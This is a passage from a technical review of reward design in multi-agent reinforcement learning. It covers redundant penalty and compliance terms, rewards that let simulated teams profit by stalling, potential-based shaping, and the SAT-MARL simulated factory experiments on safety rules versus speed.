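For robots that control their speed directly, Gadipudi and colleagues prove a limit on how much of the safety margin can be lost through imperfect imitation. If the policy never exceeds the permitted rate of approach by more than $\nu$, the loss is at most $\nu/\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.5$ per second, an excess of 0.05 metres per second reduces the margin by at most 0.1 metres. For robots that control their acceleration, the corresponding bound can allow most of the margin to be lost, so Gadipudi and colleagues rely on tests. In 17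 of 18 flights with three or five real drones and no filter, every drone reached its goal without contact.

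## Redundant terms in a combined reward

The correction penalty and the barrier term in CBF-RL overlapped, since both encouraged agents to keep their distance. Such overlaps are common because designers often combine a penalty for violations, a bonus for compliance and a time penalty in the same reward.

A term is redundant if removing it leaves the best joint policies unchanged. It may be algebraically the same as another term, or another term may already give the agents enough reason to obey the rule. Terms can also partly overlap, so that the reward counts the same damage twice. For single vehicles, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that too many terms can make tuning harder, send conflicting signals and obscure the main goal.

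### A violation penalty and a compliance reward are one term

Suppose that in each step the team loses $w_v$ if it breaks a rule, earns $w_c$ if it obeys, and pays $w_{\text{eff}}$ for the time. Let $v_t$ be 1 in a step with a violation and 0 otherwise. Leaving aside the reward for the job itself, the team receives

$$w_c(1-v_t)-w_v v_t-w_{\text{eff}}=(w_c-w_{\text{eff}})-(w_v+w_c)\,v_t .$$

The two rule terms are equivalent to a single penalty of $w_v+w_c$ plus a constant reward of $w_c$ per step. A penalty of 1 with a compliance reward of 0.3 deters violations as much as a penalty of 1.3 alone.

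If every episode has the same length, the constant adds the same amount to the return of every joint policy, so it does not change their ranking. This also holds with discounting, which changes only the size of that amount. Tuning $w_v$ and $w_c$ separately is then wasted effort, because only their sum matters.

The algebra holds only if every step without a violation earns the compliance reward. A bonus for giving way does not meet this condition, because in most steps a robot neither breaks the rule nor gives way. The bonus is therefore a separate term and can change which joint policies are best, even in episodes of fixed length.

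### When the constant pays agents to stall

Many episodes end when the team finishes its job, and the constant then rewards the team for not finishing. For example, the compliance reward might be 0.3 per step, the step penalty 0.1, the completion reward 5 and the limit 50 steps. A team that obeys the rule gains 0.2 points per step and can finish at step 15 at the earliest.

| Behaviour, without violations | Step rewards | Completion reward | Total |
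|---|---|---|---|
| Finish at step 15 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Never finish | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Finish at step 50 | 10 | 5 | 15 |

A team that stalls until the limit earns 7 more points in step rewards but forfeits 5, for a net gain of 2. It can stall by standing still, which breaks no rule.

Raising the completion reward above 7 makes finishing at step 15 better than never finishing, but the team does better still by waiting until the last permitted step to finish. Without discounting, this is true for any completion reward. With discounting, delaying completion by one step gains $\gamma\times0.2$ and loses $(1-\gamma)$ times the completion reward. At $\gamma=0.99$ and a completion reward of 5, the gain is 0.198 and the loss is 0.05. At this discount factor, finishing at once is the best choice only if the completion reward exceeds 19.8.

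The simplest remedy is to drop the compliance reward and add its weight to the penalty. Violations then reduce the return by as much as before, but each compliant step now loses 0.1 points. Finishing at step 15 scores 3.5, finishing at step 50 scores 0 and never finishing scores −5.

A negative constant can cause the opposite problem if a collision ends the episode. Early in training, the team may be unable to do the job, so it loses 5 points by trying for 50 steps. If the collision penalty is only 2, the team scores higher by crashing immediately.

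*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a study of single vehicles, suggests a check that would catch these errors. The designer takes an observed run with unwanted behaviour, changes it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and compares the two returns. If the original run has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. Here, the stalled run has a return of 10 and the run that finishes promptly has a return of 8.

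### More agents make the constant larger

In a team, the designer may add up compliance rewards over all $n$ agents but charge for time once. With $v_{i,t}$ for agent $i$'s violations, the reward per step is

$$(n\,w_c-w_{\text{eff}})-(w_v+w_c)\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_{i,t}.$$

With five agents and the same weights, the constant rises from 0.2 to 1.4. Delaying completion from step 15 to step 50 now adds 49 points, while the completion reward is still 5.

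The constant can also change sign as the team grows. With a compliance reward of 0.05, a single robot loses 0.05 points per step, so it has a reason to finish. For two robots the constant is zero, and for three it is positive. A larger team can therefore learn to stall under a reward that worked in a trial with one robot.

If the step cost also applies to each agent, the constant becomes $n(w_c-w_{\text{eff}})$. Its sign is then the same for any team size, but its magnitude still grows with the number of agents, reaching 1 point per step for five. A separate compliance reward for every rule increases it further. Averaging the rule terms over the agents would stop this growth, but it would divide the penalty for one agent's violation by the number of agents. Dropping the compliance reward avoids both problems.

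### Evidence from imitation learning

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports this bias in imitation learning, where a single agent learns to copy an expert's demonstrations. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability $D$ that an action came from the expert. One common reward is $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative. Since the agent receives nothing after the episode ends, this reward encourages it to keep the episode going.

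Their smallest example has a start, a midpoint and a goal. The expert goes straight through, while another agent returns from the midpoint to the start once before continuing to the goal. At $\gamma=0.99$, the detour scores lower than the expert's path only if the reward for the first step is less than about 2 per cent of the reward for the last step. With an ideal discriminator, the figure is 63 per cent, so the agent that goes back scores higher than the expert.

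In another test, Kostrikov and colleagues isolated the constant by fixing the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every action. Every step then earned the same reward, which contained no information about the expert. In Hopper, a simulated task in which a one-legged robot must not fall over, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score. The bias helped in this task because staying upright prolongs the episode.

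With the positive reward, a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible completely failed to learn the expert's behaviour from 600 demonstrations. Rewards that are always negative cause the opposite problem, and Kostrikov and colleagues describe agents that end episodes early to avoid further deductions.

They fix this by giving the state after the end of an episode its own reward, which the algorithm learns from the demonstrations. For the stalling team, the designer could keep giving 0.2 points per step until step 50 even if the team finishes earlier. Finishing at step 15 would then score 15, as much as finishing at step 50 and more than never finishing. But the team would no longer have a reason to hurry, because the step cost would also continue until step 50. The designer can restore that reason by continuing only the compliance reward of 0.3 per step, in which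 case finishing at step 15 scores 18.5.

### When another term already enforces the rule

A penalty can be redundant because breaking the rule already loses the team enough reward in other ways. In the earlier example of robot A at the bend in the corridor, stopping to look loses 0.4 points, the penalty for a collision is 5 points, and B is inside in 5 per cent of episodes. If a collision also destroys both loads, worth 10 points each, driving in without looking loses an average of 20 × 0.05 = 1 point without the penalty and 1.25 points with it. Both losses are greater than 0.4 points, so A should stop and look with or without the penalty.

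This redundancy depends on the traffic and on the other weights. Without the penalty, A should look only if B is in the corridor more than 2 per cent of the time; with it, the threshold is 1.6 per cent. Between these two figures, the penalty determines whether A looks. The penalty also matters if the designer later reduces the reward per delivery to 3 points. At the original risk of 5 per cent, A would then lose an average of only 0.3 points in deliveries by not looking, which is less than it loses by looking, so only the penalty makes A stop.

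Algebra shows that a compliance reward is redundant in episodes of fixed length, for all weights and all traffic. Whether another term already enforces a rule has to be tested by experiment. *SAT-MARL* found that its factory agents learned some rules without a penalty. Even a penalty that does not change which joint policies are best can speed up learning, because the agents receive it at the moment of the collision, while the loss of reward from missed deliveries comes later.

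### Counting the same damage twice

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* gives the example of a reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs. Both terms cover damage to the car, but neither is redundant, because only the collision penalty covers harm to people and other objects, and only the repair costs cover wear from rough driving.

The problem is that the weights no longer show what each event costs. Let $x$ be the damage from collisions and $z$ the wear. If one term penalises $x$ with weight $w_1$ and the other penalises $x+z$ with weight $w_2$, the total deduction is

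$$w_1x+w_2(x+z)=(w_1+w_2)\,x+w_2z .$$

A designer who lowers $w_2$ because the robots drive too timidly also reduces the total penalty for a collision. The remedy is to count the overlapping part only once, here by removing vehicle damage from the collision penalty and leaving it in the repair costs. This can be difficult in practice. For example, a penalty for breaking traffic law may include harm to other people that the collision penalty already covers.

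With multiple robots, a combined reward can also penalize the same collision more than once. If robots A and B each report a collision and the designer adds up the reports, a 5-point penalty becomes 10 points. A collision among three robots produces three reports, although it may be a single event. The designer can count events, pairs of robots or robots involved, and the choice changes the penalty for the same accident.

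### Potential-based shaping

Designers also add terms to help the agents learn, a practice called reward shaping. A robot might receive a small reward for every step towards its destination, so that it doesn't have to complete a delivery by chance before it gets any reward. Such a term should speed up learning without changing which policies are best.

Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows how an added reward can go wrong. A bicycle loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at its goal. The designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back. It can earn more by doing this forever than by reaching the goal. Klassen also cites an actual experiment in which a simulated bicycle circled its starting point,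 because it earned a reward for riding towards the goal and lost nothing for riding away.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds to the reward

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

whenever the situation changes from $s$ to $s'$. For the bicycle, the potential could rise by 3 with each step towards the goal. A step forward then adds 3 points and a step back takes them away again, so going back and forth gains nothing.

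In general, the additions cancel along the way. Over an episode of $T$ steps, they sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero wherever the episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agents don't influence the starting state, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount. The potential must also be zero when an episode stops at a time limit. Otherwise, agents could gain by being in a high-potential state when time runs out.

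The cancellation doesn't depend on what the agents observe or how they coordinate. For a team with a shared reward, it therefore preserves the ranking of all joint policies, including product policies. *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) states that, in games where each agent has its own reward and its own potential, potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. These are the joint policies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

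The theorem also has a converse. A shaping term that is not potential-based may change the equilibria for some environment and some original reward, but it can still be harmless in the environment at hand. For example, the constant from the compliance reward does no harm in episodes of fixed length.

The theory also shows how to make that constant harmless in episodes that end early. Suppose every state before the end has a potential of $-k/(1-\gamma)$, where $k$ is the constant. Then $F$ is $k$ in every step except the last, where it is $k/(1-\gamma)$. At $k=0.2$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the team would receive 20 points when the episode ends, which offsets the constant rewards it would have received by continuing.

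### Why a violation penalty is not potential-based

An ordinary violation penalty reduces a team's return more when the team breaks the rule more often. A potential-based term adds the same total to the return of every joint policy with the same starting state, so it cannot make violations less attractive overall.

Suppose the designer tries to express a 5-point collision penalty as a potential of −5 for states in which the robots touch. Without discounting, the team loses 5 points when the robots collide and gets them back when they separate. With discounting, the loss and the gain still cancel in the return. If the collision ends the episode, the final potential has to be zero, so the team loses nothing.

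Potentials can still help with safety by giving earlier feedback. The designer could keep the 5-point penalty and add a potential that falls as two robots approach each other in the corridor. The robots would lose points as they approach and regain them as they move apart, which may teach them sooner which movements lead to a collision. The 5-point penalty alone would still determine how much risk is worth taking.

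Preserving the equilibria doesn't determine which one the agents learn. In the corridor, "A goes first" and "B goes first" can both be equilibria, and shaping may make training more likely to end in one than in the other. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, add that someone still has to design a useful potential for a changing environment with many agents. They warn that poorly chosen extra rewards can lead team members to hoard resources or favour their own subtasks over the shared task.

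Published rewards often lack the safeguard. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* examined ten papers closely and found shaping in eight of them. None of the eight explicitly separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping preserved the best policies. In one, a racing car took slower lines because its reward favoured the centre of the track.

### Assignment conflicts with the same return

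Even if a term provably doesn't change which joint policies are best, it may still matter to agents whose training falls short of those policies. Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) tested a penalty of this kind in *Coordination Matters*, using a simulated team of five agents that share twelve tasks on a grid. Each free agent picks a task, travels to it and carries it out. If several agents pick the same task, the closest one keeps it and the others lose one step.

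The task reward already penalizes these conflicts indirectly, because a conflict can reduce the return by delaying work. Each agent loses 1 point for every step in which it doesn't complete a task, and the reward for completing one falls over time. Cardei and colleagues added a direct penalty of 1 point for every agent that loses a conflict, and trained three algorithms with and without it, using five random seeds. They excluded the penalty when they measured the task return.

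| Algorithm | How the agents choose | Conflict rate without penalty | Conflict rate with penalty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDQN | Centrally | 0.097 | 0.076 | −22.4% |
| QMIX | Separately, after central training | 0.141 | 0.124 | −11.7% |
| IQL | Separately, after separate training | 0.243 | 0.233 | −3.8% |

(The rates without the penalty follow from the reported rates with it and the percentage changes.) The task return changed by less than 0.4 per cent for every algorithm, or less than about 2 points, since returns in this setting are around 500 points. One additional step for the whole team lowers the return by up to 5 points.

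The penalty is redundant in terms of return, but it did affect behaviour, at least for FDQN and QMIX. The 3.8 per cent change for IQL could be noise, given only five seeds. The choice of algorithm mattered more than the penalty, since IQL with the penalty still had more than twice the conflict rate of FDQN without it.

The return hardly changed because most conflicts reduce it very little. An agent that loses a conflict receives the same 1-point penalty for that step as it would have received for travelling. The team loses more only if the conflict delays a completion enough to lower the reward for it or lengthens the episode.

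The experiment can't show whether the penalty is redundant in the strict sense, because nobody knows the best joint policies for this task. Those policies may include some conflicts, since free agents have to pick a task as long as any is available. If two agents are free and one task is left, both must pick it, and the team receives the penalty for a conflict it cannot avoid.

In the wider study, too, algorithms with similar returns sometimes behaved very differently. Cardei and colleagues compared pairs of algorithms in nine settings and found 121 pairs whose returns differed by at most 1 per cent. In 31 of these, one algorithm had at least twice as many conflicts as the other. A search that ranks rewards by task return alone, such as the one by Urgun and Gungor, would treat such pairs as nearly equal.

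For a safety rule, "redundant" should mean that removing the term changes neither the task return nor the number of violations by more than a stated tolerance. An experiment that removes terms has to report both figures, because a team that does little of its task can also have few violations. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, Cardei and colleagues found that one algorithm had 0.16 per cent of its forward moves blocked and made 0.12 deliveries per episode, while another had 2.27 per cent blocked and made 2.7 deliveries.

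## Conflicts between rules and speed in a simulated factory

Safety rules often slow a team of agents down. Some of the delay may be unavoidable because obeying the rules takes time. The rest may come from poor training, and better training could remove it while the agents still obey the rules.

### When two terms conflict

Two reward terms conflict if no single joint policy maximises both. With $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected returns from the two terms, this means that

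$$\max_\pi\,[J_1(\pi)+J_2(\pi)]\ <\ \max_\pi J_1(\pi)+\max_\pi J_2(\pi).$$

Multiplying the terms by positive weights doesn't change whether they conflict. The weights only determine how much each term gives way.

A no-collision rule and a reward for deliveries need not conflict, because a careful team can deliver everything without a collision. The rule does conflict with the efficiency term at the bend in the corridor, where robot A avoids collisions by stopping to look, which takes four steps. If the robots shared their positions, A would not have to stop and look, and most of this conflict would disappear. Whether terms conflict therefore depends on what the agents can observe.

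This conflict is in the objective, so it would remain even with perfect training. Terms can also interfere with each other only during learning, when some joint policy does well on both but agents that train on both together fail to find it. Both problems are present when the trained agents lose more speed than the rule requires.

Experiments can show that a team's delay was avoidable if a different training procedure produces a team that is faster and equally safe. Failing to find such a procedure hardly proves that the safety rule makes the delay unavoidable, because there may be a better procedure that nobody has found yet.

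Du, Gou and Cai (2025) argue in *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* that a penalty can conflict with positive rewards, so neither the policy that training produces nor the optimal one is certain to satisfy the rule. Their own method uses cost budgets. In one test, two simulated agents had to get past two obstacles to reach their goals, with a budget of either one or six collisions per 100-step episode. The collision rate during training settled near the budget in both cases, but the agents with the stricter budget took noticeably longer paths. This suggests a conflict in the objective, although a better-trained team might have found shorter safe paths.

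### Machines, paths and an emergency signal

Fabian Ritz and co-authors at LMU Munich and Siemens ran an early, direct test of conflicts between rules and speed in *SAT-MARL*. They simulated a factory with a 5×5 grid of machines and up to eight agents, each carrying one item from the entry on the left to the exit on the right. Each item needs four randomly chosen processing tasks, split into two groups of two. The agent must finish the first group before the second but can choose the order within each group.

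At each step, an agent moves in one of four directions, joins the queue for the machine at its location, or stays put. It cannot do anything else while it queues. Each machine processes one item per step. Most grid cells can hold only one agent, but four larger cells can hold half of the team, so agents can pass each other there. Only some neighbouring cells are connected. An episode lasts at most 50 steps.

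Under the four rules, agents should use only machines that suit their tasks, stay on the paths, avoid collisions, and freeze while an emergency signal is on. The simulator prevents most of the harm from breaking the first three rules. An unsuitable machine leaves the item unchanged, and an agent that tries to leave the path or enter a full cell stays where it is. A "collision" in this study is therefore an attempted move into a full cell, which the simulator blocks much as a safety filter would.

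Ritz's team calls the first three rules soft constraints and the emergency rule a hard constraint because, in the team's view, an agent gains nothing by breaking the first three but can finish sooner by ignoring the emergency signal. All four rules, including the hard constraint, enter the reward as penalties, which other gains can outweigh.

*SAT-MARL* compares seven reward schemes. The first two columns of figures in the table are rewards and the others are deductions.

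| Scheme | Item completed | Task finished | Step | Machine use | Path violation | Collision | Emergency violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion only (r0) | 5.0 | – | 0.1 | – | – | – | – |
| No penalties (r1) | – | 1.0 | 0.1 | – | – | – | – |
| Machine penalty (r2) | – | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | – | – | – |
| Path penalty (r3) | – | 1.0 | 0.1 | – | 0.1 | – | – |
| Collision penalty (r4) | – | 1.0 | 0.1 | – | – | 0.4 | – |
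| Full set (r5) | – | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Gradual (rx) | – | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0, later 0.2 | 0.1 | 0, later 0.4 | 0, later 1.0 |

The agents learned with one of three algorithms, DQN, VDN or QMIX. With DQN, each agent trains its own network and receives a reward based on its own tasks and violations. VDN and QMIX give all agents a team reward and learn how to divide the team's value among them. VDN calculates the team's value as the sum of the agents' individual values. QMIX allows more complicated combinations, as long as raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. Comparing DQN with the other two therefore also compares individual rewards with a team reward.

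Training lasted 5,000 episodes. Ritz's team trained ten networks for each condition and measured the total violations per episode and the step at which the last agent finished its tasks. The paper presents the results as training curves, without a table of final values.

### Four agents and one rule at a time

The first experiment used four DQN agents and added the penalties for machines, paths and collisions separately, at several weights. The weights appear to range from 0.1 to 0.8, based on the curve labels.

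A small penalty minimised path violations without affecting the team's speed. Reducing collisions required a larger penalty, which slowed learning only when it was very large. A small penalty also reduced wrong machine use, but the agents took longer to finish, and the delay grew with the penalty. With the full set of penalties, violations fell notably and the team needed as many steps as without penalties. Agents rewarded only for completed items did not learn the task.

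These differences make sense given what an agent gains by breaking each rule. An agent that pushes against a missing path stays where it is and loses a step, so it usually does better by moving along a real path. But if it has to wait for another agent anyway, it loses the same 0.1 points whether it pushes or stands still. Any penalty for pushing, however small, then makes standing still better.

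Trying to enter a full cell is different, because the agent inside may be about to leave. Suppose that an agent can enter a cell in the same step as the occupant leaves, and that this happens with probability $q$. Compared with waiting, an attempt saves one step if it succeeds and incurs the collision penalty $\theta$ if it fails. Ignoring discounting, it pays to try if

$$0.1\,q>\theta\,(1-q),\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad q>\frac{\theta}{\theta+0.1}.$$

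At a penalty of 0.1, trying is worthwhile if more than half of the attempts succeed. At 0.4, more than 80 per cent must succeed. This would explain why collisions needed the larger penalty. It would also mean the rule conflicts slightly with speed in the objective, contrary to the claim that agents gain nothing by breaking a soft constraint. The experiment did not test this explanation.

The reward formula may explain why the machine penalty slowed the agents. It multiplies the penalty weight by the number of machines used, not the number used wrongly, and *SAT-MARL* calls the term a "machine operation cost". If the code follows the formula, an agent loses 0.2 points even when it uses a machine correctly, and finishing a task earns only 0.8.

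This matters most early in training, when an agent doesn't yet know which machines suit its tasks. If it picks a suitable one with probability $p$, it gains an average of $p-\zeta$ points, where $\zeta$ is the machine penalty. Queueing therefore gains points on average only if the agent is right more than 20 per cent of the time at a penalty of 0.2, or more than 80 per cent at a penalty of 0.8. If the penalty applied only to wrong uses, these thresholds would be 17 and 44 per cent. Under either rule, a larger penalty gives agents less reason to try machines before they know which ones are suitable.

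### Eight agents with the full set of penalties

The second experiment doubled the number of agents to eight. With the full set of penalties, the agents broke fewer rules under all three algorithms but needed more steps than without penalties. With four agents, the same penalties had not slowed the agents down.

Penalties affected the algorithms differently. Without them, VDN agents broke fewer rules than DQN agents, but with the full set of penalties they broke more. QMIX agents broke the most rules in both cases. The effects may differ because a DQN agent loses points only for its own violations, whereas VDN and QMIX have to work out which of the eight agents caused a deduction. The experiment can't confirm this, because the algorithms differ in other ways.

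Ritz's team believes that larger groups compete for machines and paths. The agents then have to cooperate, and the team points out that blocking individual actions would not be enough because the agents could still deadlock. Competition for space could also create a real conflict between the rules and speed, since an agent that never risks a blocked move may have to wait more often in a crowded factory. But the longer working time would also occur if the penalties only made learning harder.

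### Adding the penalties gradually

The third experiment helps distinguish between these explanations. Eight agents started with only the task reward, the step cost and the path penalty, and the researchers added the other penalties around episodes 2,000 and 3,000. This approach comes from curriculum learning, in which training begins with an easier version of the problem. By the end, the agents were training with the same weights as in the full set.

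| Algorithm | Violations at the end | Steps needed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Nearly as few as with the full set from the start | Close to the number without penalties, and clearly fewer than with the full set |
| VDN | Nearly as few as with the full set | More than without penalties, and only slightly fewer than with the full set |
| QMIX | Nearly as few as with the full set, but after slower learning | Between the numbers without penalties and with the full set |

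DQN agents that learned the task first found a joint policy that was almost as safe and much faster, so most of the delay under the full set with DQN was avoidable. With VDN, changing the reward disrupted learning, and the agents recovered little of the lost speed. VDN agents act in the same factory under the same rules, so this result does not show that the rules and speed conflict in their objective. If they have the same observations as the DQN agents, they could in principle follow the same fast policy.

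The experiment does not show that the gradual introduction itself made the difference. Whenever Ritz's team changed the weights, it also reset the momentum of the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the networks, and reset the exploration rate to 0.25, so that agents again chose a quarter of their actions at random. Agents with the full set from the start had no such resets. According to the paper, their initial exploration lasted about 1,000 steps, which is only 20 full-length episodes. The later random actions may have helped the other DQN agents escape poor habits, regardless of how the penalties changed. A fair comparison would give both groups the same resets.

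Changing the weights also makes some of the agents' stored experience out of date. DQN and related algorithms learn from a memory of earlier steps. In this study the memory held up to 20,000 steps, which is at least 400 episodes if they all come from one agent. After a new penalty starts, the memory still contains collisions recorded without it, unless the researchers recalculated the rewards. The value estimates are also out of date, as they are after a multiplier changes. Ritz's team concludes that the timing and size of each new penalty probably matter a great deal, but it tested only one schedule with eight agents.

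### Freezing during an emergency

In the fourth experiment, six DQN agents worked in a factory with emergency signals. Agents had to freeze during a signal, which took time, so this rule conflicted with speed in the objective. Under the objective's weights, an agent that moves during a signal saves a step worth 0.1 points but loses 1 point, so freezing is better unless that step decides whether the agent finishes a task before the time limit.

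Agents trained with the full set of penalties from the start learned to freeze and kept violations of the other rules to a minimum, but they did not finish within 50 steps. Another team started with fewer penalties, and the researchers added the rest at about episode 2,500. This team also kept all types of violation to a minimum, and it finished in an adequate time.

The second team also had to freeze, and by the end it was training on the same penalties, so the time lost by freezing doesn't explain why the first team failed to finish. The first team's policy was worse by its own reward, because it earned less for its tasks or took longer without being much safer. Ritz et al. suspect that some penalties discourage exploration when present from the start. For instance, an agent that loses a point for moving during a signal may learn to move less at other times too.

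The time measure makes it hard to tell how badly the first team failed. It records when the last agent finishes, so a team in which five of the six agents completed their items would get the same result as one in which none did. The second team also had the benefit of renewed exploration, as in the third experiment.

The paper does not compare the emergency penalty with a budget or a filter. The factory's four rules could become four separate costs, but training would then have to deal with several exceeded budgets at once. Du and colleagues extend MACPO's recovery step to this situation by reducing a weighted sum of the costs that are over budget. If cost $j$ exceeds its budget by $P_j>0$, its weight is

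$$\beta_j=\frac{e^{P_j}}{\sum_{q:\,P_q>0}e^{P_q}} .$$

With excesses of 2 and 1, the weights are 73 and 27 per cent. Du and colleagues argue that this step can bring a policy back within all its budgets. But if two rules conflict, lowering the weighted sum can reduce one cost while raising the other.

### Are the factory rewards potential-based?

Ritz's team based its rewards on potential-based shaping, the form of extra reward that provably leaves the best policies unchanged. The potential $\Phi$ is a running score that rises by 1 for every finished task and falls by 0.1 for every step, 0.4 for every collision, and so on. The reward for a step is the change in this score.

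The theorem ensures that an added reward does not distort the original one. The factory has no original reward, because the researchers deliberately put every requirement into the potential instead. Before shaping, all joint policies therefore have a return of zero and are equally good. If the theorem applies, they must still be equally good after shaping, so shaping cannot give the agents a reason to finish tasks or obey rules.

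In the fourth experiment, Ritz's team met the theorem's conditions by using no discounting and moving the agents to a final state with zero potential at the end of each episode. Because the starting potential is also zero, the changes in potential sum to zero over an episode, so every joint policy has a return of zero. The table shows three cases for a single agent, leaving out the machine cost.

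| Behaviour | Score before the final state | Reward for moving to the final state | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes four tasks in 30 steps and obeys every signal | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Finishes four tasks in 25 steps and ignores signals five times | −3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Stands still for 50 steps | −5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

The final reward cancels all the reward the agent has gained or lost. At any point in an episode, the future return is $-\Phi(s)$ whatever the agent does next, so an agent with accurate value estimates would value all six actions equally.

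The agents clearly did learn something, so either the estimates were inaccurate or the reward in the code differed from the description. For example, the code may have left the final reward out of training. Or the effect of the final reward may not yet have spread to earlier steps. DQN estimates later rewards with a copy of its network, which Ritz's team updated every 4,000 training steps. If each agent trained once per step, the 5,000 episodes allowed at most 62 updates, and each would spread the effect of the final reward back roughly one more step. The final reward might therefore have had little effect on early decisions in a 50-step episode.

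The first three experiments do not have this problem because they don't meet the theorem's conditions. They calculate the change in potential without discounting, but the agents discount their rewards by $\gamma=0.95$. With a starting potential of zero, the return is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_T)+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_t).$$

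This depends on the final score, which these experiments don't reset to zero, and on the score at every earlier step. The agents therefore have a reason to finish tasks early and avoid violations. Ritz's team acknowledges the mismatch in discounting and infers from the fourth experiment that its practical effect is negligible. That inference is unsafe because that experiment's reward, as described, gives the agents nothing to maximise.

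The results of the first three experiments are still useful as tests of ordinary rewards and penalties. Each finished task adds 1 point and each collision subtracts 0.4, as in any weighted sum. The link to potential-based shaping does not guarantee that the penalties leave the best policies for the task unchanged. That guarantee would require keeping the task reward and the penalties outside the potential.

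### Later work on the factory and on blocked doorways

*Specification Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an extended version of the study, again trained up to eight agents in the factory with DQN, VDN and QMIX, and reports that they can learn to satisfy a given set of requirements. It is not an independent check, because it comes from the same group and uses the same simulation. Ritz's university page, *Dr. Fabian Ritz*, which runs to early 2024, lists related student theses but no replication, and no other group appears to have published one.

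Members of the group returned to agents blocking each other in a different simulation. In *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024) placed two agents in separate rooms joined by a single doorway. Each agent earned 50 points for reaching a target in the other's room and lost 1 point per step. The researchers prepared the agents separately, as if they came from different manufacturers. Both therefore took the shortest route, reached the doorway at the same moment and stayed there until the 30-step limit.

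Both agents in this example could reach their targets if one let the other through first, so the step cost and the reward for reaching the target don't conflict. The agents fail because each was trained without the other. The usual remedy would be to train them together, but Altmann and colleagues looked for one that works when joint training isn't possible.

Two remedies for the deadlock each gave one agent a longer route to the door. For agents that planned their routes, the first remedy made the cost of a step depend on the agent's location. The pair then needed an average of 16.8 steps to reach both targets. For agents that learned, the second remedy added an intermediate target whenever both agents were equally far from their goals. The pair then took 13 steps on average, but training succeeded in only six of ten runs. Both remedies required the designer to know about the deadlock in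 advance.

Altmann and colleagues trace such failures to how designers divide a specification. They write $F^*$ for what the whole system should do and $\hat F_i$ for what the designer asks of agent $i$. Every agent can meet its own $\hat F_i$ while the team violates $F^*$. At the doorway, each agent took a shortest route as instructed, but nobody had told either agent to account for the other. They suggest human feedback could help find and correct such gaps, but did not test this. *HypRL* (2025), from a different group, starts with requirements in a formal logic that can relate the behaviour of several agents, and describes reward design for complex multi-agent tasks as a significant unsolved challenge.

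### Does a rule that needs no penalty belong in the specification?

Ritz's team suggests that training could also improve the specification, the full list of what the factory should do. They write that requirements that aren't needed in the reward "might not rightfully belong in the specification". This has some appeal because lists of requirements often contain duplicates, which test runs could help to find.

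But a penalty is unnecessary in the reward if the trained agents happen to obey the rule without it. That is a much weaker condition than the one for leaving a rule out of a specification, where the other requirements must ensure that any system meeting them also obeys the rule. The agents' obedience may depend on the layout, the traffic and the other weights. Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2022) themselves remark in *Capturing Dependencies within Machine Learning via a Formal Process Model* that learned models come to fulfil requirements in a seemingly uncontrollable manner.

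In the simulated factory, teams of six or eight agents broke more rules than teams of four, so a rule that needs no penalty in a small team may need one in a larger team. Agents without penalties also kept breaking soft constraints throughout training, even though Ritz's team considered these violations useless to the agents. The simulator made collisions harmless by blocking them, so a test in such a simulator can't show whether a real factory needs a rule against them.

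Removing a penalty from the reward is also easier to reverse than removing the rule from the specification. If the rule stays in the specification, engineers continue to count violations and will notice when a change in traffic makes the penalty necessary, whereas they may stop counting if they delete the rule. Only the fourth experiment had emergency signals, so agents in the first three could not violate the emergency-stop rule, and removing its penalty would have changed nothing. Under the suggested test, engineers would have deleted the factory's most important safety rule because no emergency had occurred during training.

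## Penalties that discourage cooperation

When a task needs two agents to act at the same moment, a penalty for failed attempts can stop a team from trying at all, even though the best joint policy never incurs the penalty. Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation. An agent estimates an action's value by averaging its results over whatever its teammates do, and early in training they act mostly at random. The action that the best joint policy needs can then look worse than doing nothing.

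### When a lone attempt costs more than it gains

Suppose two hunters stand next to their prey. If both try to catch it in the same step, the team earns 10 points. If only one tries, the team loses 2 points, and if neither tries, its score doesn't change. Warehouse robots face the same problem when a crate takes two of them to lift and tips over if one lifts alone.

If the teammate joins in with probability $q$, an attempt earns an average of

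$$10q-2(1-q)=12q-2,$$

which is positive only if $q$ is above 1/6. Each hunter has six actions, namely four moves, staying put and catching. A teammate that picks among all six at random therefore catches with a probability of exactly 1/6, and an attempt earns nothing on average. For a penalty of $w$, the threshold is $w/(10+w)$.

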